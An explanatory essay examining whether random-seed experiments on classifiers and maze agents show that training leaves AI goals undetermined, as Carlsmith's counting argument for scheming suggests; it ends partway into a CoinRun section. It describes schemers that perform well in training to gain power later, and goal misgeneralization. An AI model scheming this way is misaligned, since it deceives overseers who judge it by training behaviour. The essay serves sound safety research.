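# From different behaviour to different goals: what seed studies can and cannot show

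## What are seed studies, and why do they matter to the argument about scheming?

A seed study is an experiment in which researchers train a neural network several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the resulting models. Researchers run these studies mainly to learn how far they can rely on the result of a single training run. Since 2022, the studies have also come up in a debate about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power later for some other goal. Networks trained from different seeds often score similarly on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones, and some readers take this as a sign that training does not determine a model's goals. They may be right, but the experiments measure behaviour, which can differ for reasons unrelated to goals.

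### What changes when the seed changes

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, by a method called stochastic gradient descent, so that the network makes fewer errors on its training examples or earns more reward. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists several sources of chance in training: the random draw of the starting weights, the shuffling of the examples before each pass through the data, and dropout, which sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random. A pseudo-random number generator determines these choices, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Training again with the same seed and everything else held fixed produces the same network.

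The seed carries no information about the task. If two seeds yield models that behave differently, the data and the objective cannot explain the difference, because both runs had the same ones. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between networks as any other source of randomness. He found that the result depended on how long training ran.

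### Alike in distribution, different out of distribution

An input is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution if it comes from a different one. For a classifier trained on photographs, a new photograph from the same collection is in distribution and a pencil sketch is not.

Jordan measured how much the seed matters in each case. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and the luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test images. That looks like a real difference in quality. To check, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so most of the luck belonged to the particular images. He then estimated how much the networks would differ on an unlimited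 supply of such images:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of test images, err_S is a network's error rate on the whole test set, err_i records whether it gets image *i* wrong, and the variances are taken across seeds. The formula takes the variance in error rates and subtracts the variance that would arise if errors on separate images were independent. The remainder is real variation between networks, and it came to a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points.

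The seed mattered more on unfamiliar images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and found a real spread in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. From this he calculates that fifty runs will on average include a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. He says the reason is unknown.

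D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the underlying condition underspecification in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of data, because checking only in-distribution performance gives no basis for choosing between them. Related ideas had circulated under other names, but D'Amour and colleagues showed how widespread the condition was in working systems.

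The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that rate but not β and D separately. A β of 0.4 with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.3 with ten. D'Amour and colleagues fitted two such pairs to the same early data and got forecasts of the peak that were orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure returned one pair or the other depending on where it started.

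For deep networks, the seed replaces the starting point. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on clean pictures only weakly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. They also fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the copies diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

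The variation between copies matters more here than the fall in accuracy. If only a wrong rule had fit the training data, every copy should have learned that rule and failed in the same way. Variation suggests that more than one rule fit the data. Agreement between seeds would not show that only one did, though, because the training method can produce the same rule every time even when others fit.

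The size of the effect varies a great deal. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports models whose in-distribution accuracy did not depend on starting weights or data order. But changing either one could shift their out-of-distribution accuracy, by more than 90 per cent in the most extreme case.

"Alike" usually means equal average scores, and models with equal averages can still give different individual answers. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among language models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that accuracy was mostly consistent, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different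 Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed some of the same models through training and compared the probabilities they gave to each next word. For a stretch early in training, the seeds moved apart while every model was getting better at prediction. Later the seeds converged again in the larger models but not in the smallest. All of these models were small, with 410 million weights or fewer.

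### Scheming and the counting argument

The safety debate is about a different kind of model, one with goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes the fullest case for expecting schemers. A schemer in his sense pursues goals, understands that it is in training, and performs well there as part of a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that a model would be scheming if present-day methods made it goal-directed and gave it enough understanding of its situation.

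Much of that estimate rests on the counting argument. Carlsmith sets it out in two forms, and the difference between them is easy to miss. The strict form runs:

- Premise: several kinds of model would earn high reward in training. Some want exactly what the designers reward, some want a close correlate of it, some want the reward itself, and some are schemers.
- Premise: every kind except the schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or reward.
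- Premise: a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it, because the goal only has to give the model a reason to do well in training for now.
- Conclusion: more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so, other things equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

To get from "more possible schemers" to "probably a schemer", the strict form needs training to pick among the candidates more or less evenly. Carlsmith is unsure that it does. Training methods have inductive biases, tendencies to favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well, and these might favour a whole class of models. He compares it to guessing where Bob has gone for dinner: ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tell you rather little if Bob may just prefer Mexican food. So the version that moves him is a looser one, which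 he calls hazy:

- Premise: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, if scheming is a good strategy.
- Premise: nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them.
- Conclusion: the possibility deserves substantial weight.

He describes this version as "unprincipled and informal". Other writers reject counting altogether. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, for example, objects to treating the possible outcomes as equally likely.

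Seed studies are most directly relevant to the second premise of the hazy form. If training reliably led every run to the same goal, we could begin to explain why training might avoid scheming. That would be harder to explain if the goal changed with the seed.

### How seed studies entered the debate

The connection between seed studies and scheming goes back at least to Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They use "path dependence" to mean the sensitivity of a finished model's behaviour to the details of its training. When it is high, small changes early in training can lead to quite different models. They break the idea into eight parts, the first of which is variance across runs, or how much the final models differ if training is repeated with new seeds. They add that for more capable systems, the interesting properties would include "deceptiveness"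 and "goal", and they ask whether these vary from run to run.

The post raises this question but does not answer it, and it reports no experiment on the goals of models trained from different seeds. It is "mostly agnostic" about how path-dependent training is and invites readers to investigate.

Hubinger drew on seed results in a talk the same year, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (deceptive alignment is his term for scheming). As evidence for high path dependence, he cited a study in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, generalised very differently. He also gave evidence for low path dependence, and said he leaned slightly towards that view. Another example in the talk shows how training can favour one of two rules that both fit the data. A classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and could use either colour or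 shape to do so. When the colours are then swapped, he says, the network always goes by colour.

Carlsmith accepts that the BERT result and others like it are some evidence that a network's starting weights matter, but doubts that they show much about path dependence. These results also fit a picture in which training works as if it drew random weights repeatedly until a network happened to perform well, then kept that one. On this picture, the route through training hardly matters, but different seeds can still give different networks because each is a separate draw. A seed study would then be a small sample from the range of models that training can produce, which is roughly what the counting argument is about. The sample helps only if we can tell what goals its models have.

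By then, other writers were describing goals in the terms D'Amour and colleagues had used for classifiers. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) consider two settings of a network's weights that do equally well in training but differ in testing. They say that inductive biases and random effects, such as the starting weights, determine which one training finds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise considers several goals that all fit the training rewards. Its greatest uncertainty is whether the goal that emerges will be an undesirable long-term one, which it describes as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

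### The inference, step by step

A reader who wants to use a seed study as support for the counting argument needs something like the following chain.

1. Models trained from different seeds behave alike in training.
2. They behave differently out of distribution.
3. So they have different goals.
4. So training leaves a model's goals open.
5. So goals that lead to scheming deserve substantial probability.

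The experiments above support the first two steps well, at least for classifiers and if "alike" means equal scores. The discussion below examines the move from step 2, which is about the models' behaviour, to step 3, which is about their goals. Accuracy measurements alone can't justify that move, because they only measure behaviour. The last two steps have their own difficulties, but they also depend on step 3.

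Call the disagreement in step 2 behavioural divergence. There are at least three ways to read it.

The models may have different goals. A goal here means an outcome that a model chooses its actions to achieve, changing them when circumstances change. Suppose two people walk their dogs along the same path every morning, one to exercise the dog and the other to get to the café at the far end. An observer couldn't tell which person had which goal until the path closed, when one would head for the nearest field and the other would take the road to the café. If the models differ in this way, step 3 is correct.

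Models trained from different seeds may behave differently because they follow different heuristics, rather than because they have different goals. A heuristic is a rule that a model applies when it meets a certain cue, whether or not doing so brings about any outcome. Suppose two garden lamps come on every evening at six, one because of a timer and the other because of a light sensor. During an eclipse at noon, only the lamp with the sensor comes on. The lamps worked differently all along, but neither has a goal.

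Or the divergence may come from capability failures, where a model lacks the ability that the new input requires. Two tourists with phrasebook Spanish can both order coffee in Madrid. In a village with a strong dialect, one gets tea and the other gets nothing, although both wanted coffee.

A single agent can show why these are hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world, with an expert bot to follow. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which they count as a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept losing reward. They say the agent was pursuing an unintended goal, which was to follow its partner. But "follow the partner" could also be a heuristic,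 with the partner as its cue.

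## Did text classifiers that disagree learn different rules, or fail in different ways?

The BERT study that Hubinger cited, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), is still one of the clearest cases of models that behave alike in distribution and differently outside it. On one kind of unfamiliar sentence, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. They may have learned different rules, or they may all have lacked an ability that the sentences required and failed in different ways. There is good evidence for both explanations, because the models fell into groups that used different shortcuts and none of them had mastered the grammar. But a shortcut for labelling sentences isn't a goal, so the study can't by itself show that models that behave differently have different goals.

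### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that learns from a large body of text, partly by filling in missing words. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a specific task. Here the task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The training data came from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs.

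McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT. They varied only the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT that outputs the label. The copies therefore had much more in common than networks trained from scratch with different seeds. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would have made the models vary even more.

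All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MNLI pairs. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs. Of the 9,815 test pairs, all the copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The out-of-distribution test was HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to catch models that use shortcuts. One such shortcut is the lexical overlap heuristic, which predicts that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. It correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". But because "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words, the heuristic wrongly predicts that it implies the same hypothesis.

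The heuristic works well on MNLI. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit it and 261 that contradicted it. Even those 261 may do little to discourage it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could learn a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic for everything else.

HANS contains 30 kinds of sentence pair, with 1,000 examples of each. In half of them, lexical overlap or a narrower version of it gives the right answer, and all the copies did well on those. In the other half the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Scores there were mostly low, and they varied most on the five kinds that test lexical overlap directly:

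| Kind of sentence | Premise / hypothesis | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
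| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The hypothesis does not follow in any of the pairs in the table. McCoy and colleagues accepted either "contradiction" or "neutral" as correct, and took chance accuracy to be 50 per cent.

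### What the scores imply

A copy that guessed would get about half of the pairs right. A copy that scores 0 per cent on 1,000 swapped sentences must have answered "entailment" every time. So a score of 0 is as good a sign of a consistent rule as a score of 100, and the obvious candidate is lexical overlap.

The HANS paper suggests that the lowest scorers could probably tell a subject from an object. The single BERT model tested there also scored 0 per cent on swapped sentences, but another researcher had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least a rough distinction between subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that a short period of fine-tuning erased this ability. They suggest instead that the MNLI training data never made clear how the distinction bears on inference. The evidence for the ability is indirect,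 because it comes from BERT before fine-tuning.

They also retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs, an addition of about 8 per cent. It then did very well on HANS, so BERT could learn what the test required. But when they held back some kinds of sentence from the extra training, the results on those kinds were mixed. BERT handled sentences that began with words like "probably", but it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another on passive sentences. It scored 0 per cent on passives whose hypothesis did follow, probably because the extra training included only passives whose hypothesis did not.

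Paid online workers made mistakes in both directions on HANS, as people do when they find a task hard. They got 76 per cent right overall, with 75 per cent on pairs where the hypothesis followed and 77 per cent where it didn't. The models' mistakes, by contrast, nearly all went one way, which is what a rule would produce.

Even the best copy scored only 66 per cent on swapped sentences. That is modestly above chance if chance is 50 per cent, but this comparison may be too generous. The models chose among three labels, two of which counted as correct, so picking labels at random would have scored about 67 per cent. Every copy got at least 93 per cent of the lexical overlap pairs right when the hypothesis did follow, so the best copy wasn't picking at random, but it had not learned to tell who did what to whom either.

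On passive sentences, no copy scored above 4 per cent when the hypothesis reversed the roles, and every copy scored at least 99 per cent when the hypothesis had them right. All 100 copies therefore accepted the hypothesis almost regardless of who had done what. Some copies had relaxed the heuristic for active sentences, but none had learned the grammar that would make it unnecessary.

How much would we expect two copies to disagree? On a question with two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, and a mistake by one tells us nothing about whether the other is mistaken, the share of items on which they disagree is

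$$D = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

For two copies with the same accuracy *a*, the expected disagreement rate becomes 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is about 45 per cent when accuracy is 66 per cent. Two copies with the best score on swapped sentences could therefore disagree on nearly half of them just by making independent mistakes, so that much disagreement would not show that they followed different rules.

A copy that scores 0 per cent and a copy that scores 66 per cent disagree on exactly 66 per cent of the sentences, because the first is always wrong and they differ wherever the second is right. This doesn't depend on how their mistakes are related. The score of 0 points to a rule, but a disagreement rate of 66 per cent would not be enough to identify the rule if we knew nothing else. Two copies that each scored 66 per cent could disagree on anywhere from none of the sentences, if they made the same mistakes,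 to 68 per cent, if their mistakes never coincided. Two copies that both scored 0 per cent would agree on every sentence, because both would always be wrong.

Could the spread be luck with the test sentences? With 1,000 items and an average accuracy of 19 per cent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The standard deviation across copies was 17 points, so sampling error accounts for well under one per cent of the variance. The differences between copies are real, at least for this construction. The 1,000 sentences share a single template and differ only in their nouns and verbs, so they measure one construction very precisely and say little about others.

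### When disagreement reflects error

Disagreement on MNLI itself is easier to attribute to ordinary error. Jordan, whose image classifiers differed very little in true quality, also found that a network's mistakes on separate test images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of his networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97 per cent would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. If the same independence held for every pair of images, test accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points across seeds, close to the observed 0.149.

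The same reasoning gives a rough check on the BERT copies. Two copies disagree on 6.9 per cent of MNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, their scores would have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and the range across 100 copies would be about 0.9 points. The actual range was 1.2 points, so much of the small difference in their MNLI scores is probably luck.

Jordan traces this kind of luck to class-wise calibration. Suppose that between 30 and 40 per cent of networks call each picture in some group a cat. If the training procedure is calibrated, between 30 and 40 per cent of those pictures really are cats. Networks trained from different seeds therefore disagree in proportion to how weak the evidence is, and two networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as one network errs. For two-class tasks, calibration also implies that the variance in test accuracy is close to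 the error rate divided by twice the number of test items. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class versions of his image task, and it fitted almost perfectly.

If disagreement matches the error rate in this way, we can infer that some items are hard, but nothing about what goal, if any, each network has. The BERT copies don't quite fit this pattern. They were wrong on about 16 per cent of MNLI pairs but disagreed on only 7 per cent, whereas independent mistakes would have produced disagreement on at least 27 per cent. So the copies shared most of their mistakes. Some of these were on pairs that are arguably mislabelled, but others were on pairs with high lexical overlap, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence of a shared heuristic.

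Sometimes a seed produces a bad training run. van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers among their 50 small language models by comparing each model's final accuracy with that of others the same size. Only two models, both with 410 million weights, fell more than two standard deviations from the average on any of the four tasks. These were also the only two runs in which the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, had suddenly spiked. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) left out the same two runs for this reason in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. This kind of difference appears in distribution, and researchers can usually explain it from the training record.

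Bad runs can't explain the HANS result, though. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase task and estimated how much their true accuracy varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, which had some runs that went badly wrong. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version, and none of their copies did noticeably worse than the others on MNLI.

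For unfamiliar data, a useful check comes from Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Earlier work had shown that, for many changes of data, a network's accuracy out of distribution rises in a straight line with its accuracy in distribution, after a standard rescaling. Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks agreed with each other, and found that agreement followed a line too. Where both patterns held, the two lines had almost the same slope and height:

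$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{out}}) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{in}}) + c$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{out}}) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{in}}) + c$$

Here Acc is a network's accuracy, Agr is the share of items on which two networks agree, and Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling. "In" and "out" mean in and out of distribution, and *s* and *c* are the slope and intercept of the shared line. A researcher can use this line to estimate accuracy on new data without knowing any of the right answers. For the distribution shifts where the pattern held, the estimates were typically within about two percentage points of the true accuracy. In these cases, the networks' extra mistakes on the new data are enough to explain why they disagree more on it.

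The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17, a set of cancer tissue images, or for pictures from wildlife cameras. On Camelyon17, networks with the same accuracy in distribution had very different accuracies outside it. A line through the accuracies explained only 26 per cent of the variation, and a line through the agreement rates only 23 per cent. HANS looks similar to Camelyon17, since classifiers with almost equal scores on MNLI scored anywhere from 0 to 66 per cent on swapped sentences. Where the linear pattern fails, error in distribution can't account for the networks' disagreement, but this doesn't prove that they learned different rules.

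*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the check to models that, like the BERT copies, start from shared pretrained weights. The pattern appeared reliably when the models began with different random weights in the final classifier. When they differed only in the order or selection of training examples, they kept agreeing on new data even as their accuracy fell, so they were making the same mistakes. The pattern also failed for different pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned.

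One test in that paper is directly relevant to HANS. Language models fine-tuned on MNLI were tested on SNLI, another general collection of sentence pairs, and when their classifiers started from random values, their disagreement tracked their error. So models trained on MNLI can show ordinary error on one new test and something more systematic on another. The difference may well come from the tests, because HANS, unlike SNLI, contains only pairs chosen because a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, or as controls on which the two agree.

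### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

A spread can also arise because some seeds acquire an ability that others miss. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They trained their best model on pairs of squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Of five copies that differed only in the order of the training pictures, four scored close to 100 per cent on all three new kinds of object, and the fifth did much worse on all three. Copies of another model, trained on handwritten characters, split three to two in the same way.

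It seems that most copies learned the general idea of sameness and the others did not. The weaker copies did worse on every new kind of object and did not do better on any test. If they had learned a different rule of similar quality, we would expect them to do better on some pictures.

Still, low accuracy does not always mean that an ability is missing. The models in this study that were trained on coloured shapes had a median accuracy of only 55 per cent on handwritten characters. But Tartaglini and colleagues found that the numerical scores behind the models' answers usually ranked "same" pairs above "different" ones. The models reached 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. They could mostly tell the two kinds of pair apart, but their cutoff between "same" and "different" was in the wrong place.

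The study also includes a failure that looks much more like the swapped sentences in HANS. In one set of line drawings, every "different" pair consisted of two mirror images, and the best model labelled all of these pairs "same". Tartaglini and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model had learned a concept of sameness that ignores reflection. A model that couldn't process the drawings properly would have labelled some of these pairs correctly.

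### Evidence for different rules

McCoy and colleagues thought their copies differed because training on MNLI could produce many sets of weights that met the training objective equally well. The starting weights and the order of the examples would then decide, more or less arbitrarily, which set each copy reached. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the same MNLI models.

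Their method starts with two copies whose weights are θ_A and θ_B, and makes a series of blends of the two:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Each value of α gives a complete set of weights, and so a working model. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss of these blended models on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss stays low all the way from one copy to the other, the two copies are linearly connected. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with the two copies lying in the same valley. If the loss rises in between, there is a ridge separating them. The height of the ridge is

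$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

where *L* is the loss. The formula takes the point at which a blend does worst compared with the weighted average of the two original copies.

They first compared the five copies that did best on lexical overlap in HANS with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were connected to one another, but ridges separated the two groups. They then measured the highest ridge on any stretch of the line between each pair of copies, and used this to sort the copies into two clusters. The sorting used only the loss on MNLI and no HANS sentences, but a copy's cluster still predicted its score on lexical overlap well, and much better than how steeply the loss rose around that copy.

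This result alone doesn't rule out that the copies in one cluster were simply more able than those in the other. The best evidence against that explanation comes from another part of HANS, which tests the assumption that a premise implies every complete clause or phrase within it. Under that assumption, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Copies that did badly on lexical overlap tended to do well here, and vice versa. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster was sensitive to sentence structure and had picked up a structural shortcut, while the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

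A difference in general ability would have favoured the same copies on both tests, so the crossover suggests that the clusters failed in different ways. The crossover is a little puzzling, because a model that only checked for shared words should accept "The artist slept" too. Perhaps the smaller cluster had also learned to treat words such as "if" and "unless" as a reason to reject, which requires no knowledge of word order.

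Juneja and colleagues tested whether further training would bring the clusters together, using a second task in which models decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The models again formed two clusters that behaved differently on unfamiliar sentences. As training went on, some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster, while models near the middle of either cluster became more settled in it.

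The boundary between the clusters is not sharp, however. Copies near the edge of one cluster behaved a little more like copies in the other, so "two rules" simplifies what may be a range of mixtures. The clusters also differed somewhat in their MNLI scores, so the copies were not perfectly alike in distribution. A ridge between two models shows that their weights lie in different regions, but not what either model computes. Other researchers have suggested that some ridges disappear when the units of one network are reordered, which changes the weights but not the behaviour. That seems less likely to matter here, because all the copies began from the same pretrained BERT and the ridges correspond to differences in behaviour.

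An earlier experiment, described in McCoy and colleagues' paper on the 100 copies, shows more directly that the seed can determine which rule a network learns. Its designers built an artificial training set that two rules fitted equally well, then trained 100 copies of each of six types of network. For some types, every copy learned the same rule. For others, some copies mostly followed one rule and some mostly followed the other. Whether the seed matters therefore depends on the type of network as well as on the data.

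### Does the spread persist in later models?

HANS gets easier as models improve. In the original HANS tests, BERT did noticeably better on lexical overlap than three models without its large-scale pretraining, though still far below chance. If a model had fully mastered the grammar, every seed would score close to 100 per cent and the spread would disappear. The seeds would then agree on these sentences, but that wouldn't show whether they agreed on some other question that their training data had left open.

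More recent comparisons of language models trained from different seeds mostly find small differences. Kishino and colleagues measured how far apart the models' predictions were on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For seven seeds of a 410-million-weight model, the gap was about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Between models of different sizes it ranged from 0.15 to 1.7, and fine-tuning a model typically moved its predictions by 0.4. By this measure, changing the seed matters less than most other changes a developer might make.

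But the text came from the same source as the models' training data, and the BERT copies also looked nearly interchangeable when McCoy and colleagues tested them on MNLI. The 2024 work on agreement included much larger models, among them versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and found that models fine-tuned from different starting points followed one common line from MNLI to SNLI. SNLI was new data, but it was also not designed so that a shortcut and the correct rule would give different answers. Tests designed that way can reveal large differences, as in the 2025 paper on predicting behaviour from interpretation, although that paper used models trained for the purpose, not large general ones. The newer results show that seeds often make little difference on average, but they are a poor guide to cases chosen because the average hides them.

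### What a classifier can tell us about goals

The BERT copies give us no chance to see a model change its actions to reach an outcome. A copy reads a pair of sentences and outputs a label, which has no effect on the next pair. It has no obstacle to get around and no second route to the same result. Describing a copy as wanting to accept hypotheses that repeat the premise's words would add no predictions to those the heuristic already makes.

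So the different behaviour of these models doesn't show that they had different goals. The crossover between the clusters is good evidence that copies learned different heuristics, and the failure on passives is good evidence of a shortcoming that every copy shared, but both can be explained without assuming that any copy was pursuing an outcome.

The study may still be of some use to someone who thinks that training does not determine an agent's goals. All the copies started with what BERT had learned about language, including, it seems, something about subjects and objects. After the same fine-tuning, they differed in how they used it. Two agents with the same skills and different goals would differ in a similar way. If a seed can affect how a classifier uses what it has learned, it is at least reasonable to ask whether a seed could affect what an agent uses its skills for.

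In some ways, the analogy is also less helpful to the counting argument. The 100 seeds fell into two overlapping clusters rather than producing 100 unrelated rules, and both clusters relied on shortcuts that usually gave the right answer in training. On passive sentences, where the seeds could also have differed, they all made the same mistake. Training therefore left room for the seeds to differ, but only within a fairly narrow range. Adding a modest number of the right examples removed most of the errors.

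Studying goals more directly requires a system whose actions have consequences. For example, if an agent has learned to find a reward marked by an object in a maze, researchers can move the object away from the reward's old location and see which of the two the agent goes to. They can also block its usual path. If the agent finds another way to the same object, that behaviour needs an explanation, and a classifier that only gives each pair of sentences a fixed label could never show it.

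## Can equally capable agents from different seeds pursue different targets?

They can, at least in small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained hundreds of agents with different seeds to reach a coloured line in a maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). When they replaced the line with two objects that each partly matched it, equally skilful agents went to different ones. But much of the disagreement seems to come from how each agent recognises its target, so it is less clear that the agents have different goals.

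### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

The maze agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In an unfamiliar setting, such an agent may stop behaving sensibly, or it may keep its skills and use them to pursue something its designers did not intend. The second case is called goal misgeneralization, and a useful definition has to distinguish it from the first.

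Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements. One is that the agent is trying to earn some reward, perhaps not the one its designers chose. The other is that it is a "device", which responds to what it observes in a fixed way. If τ is a record of the movements, R a possible reward and d a possible device, the explanations give τ these probabilities:

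$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is each candidate's weight before anyone looks at the movements. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths through a grid. For paths that led directly to the place where the goal had been in training, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent, and not a device, had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, the probability fell to 0.07. So the definition sorted the two kinds of failure correctly. However, the devices in this test could sense only what kind of square lay directly in front of them. A device that always stepped towards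 the nearest yellow pixel might explain much more, so the answer depends on which devices are considered. Langosco and colleagues also accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training or a change of prompt would make it do the task well. The agent must also behave as if it were pursuing some other task. If an agent cannot see its intended target and goes skilfully to something else, the first definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, but the second would not unless the agent could quickly learn to find the target.

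Shah and colleagues say explicitly that neither definition requires a goal inside the network. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs, which they describe as having the goal of detecting rulers. Another is a large language model that had seen ten worked examples, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Both models could be following heuristics. The definitions are therefore better at excluding incompetence than at excluding rules without aims.

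### CoinRun

The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

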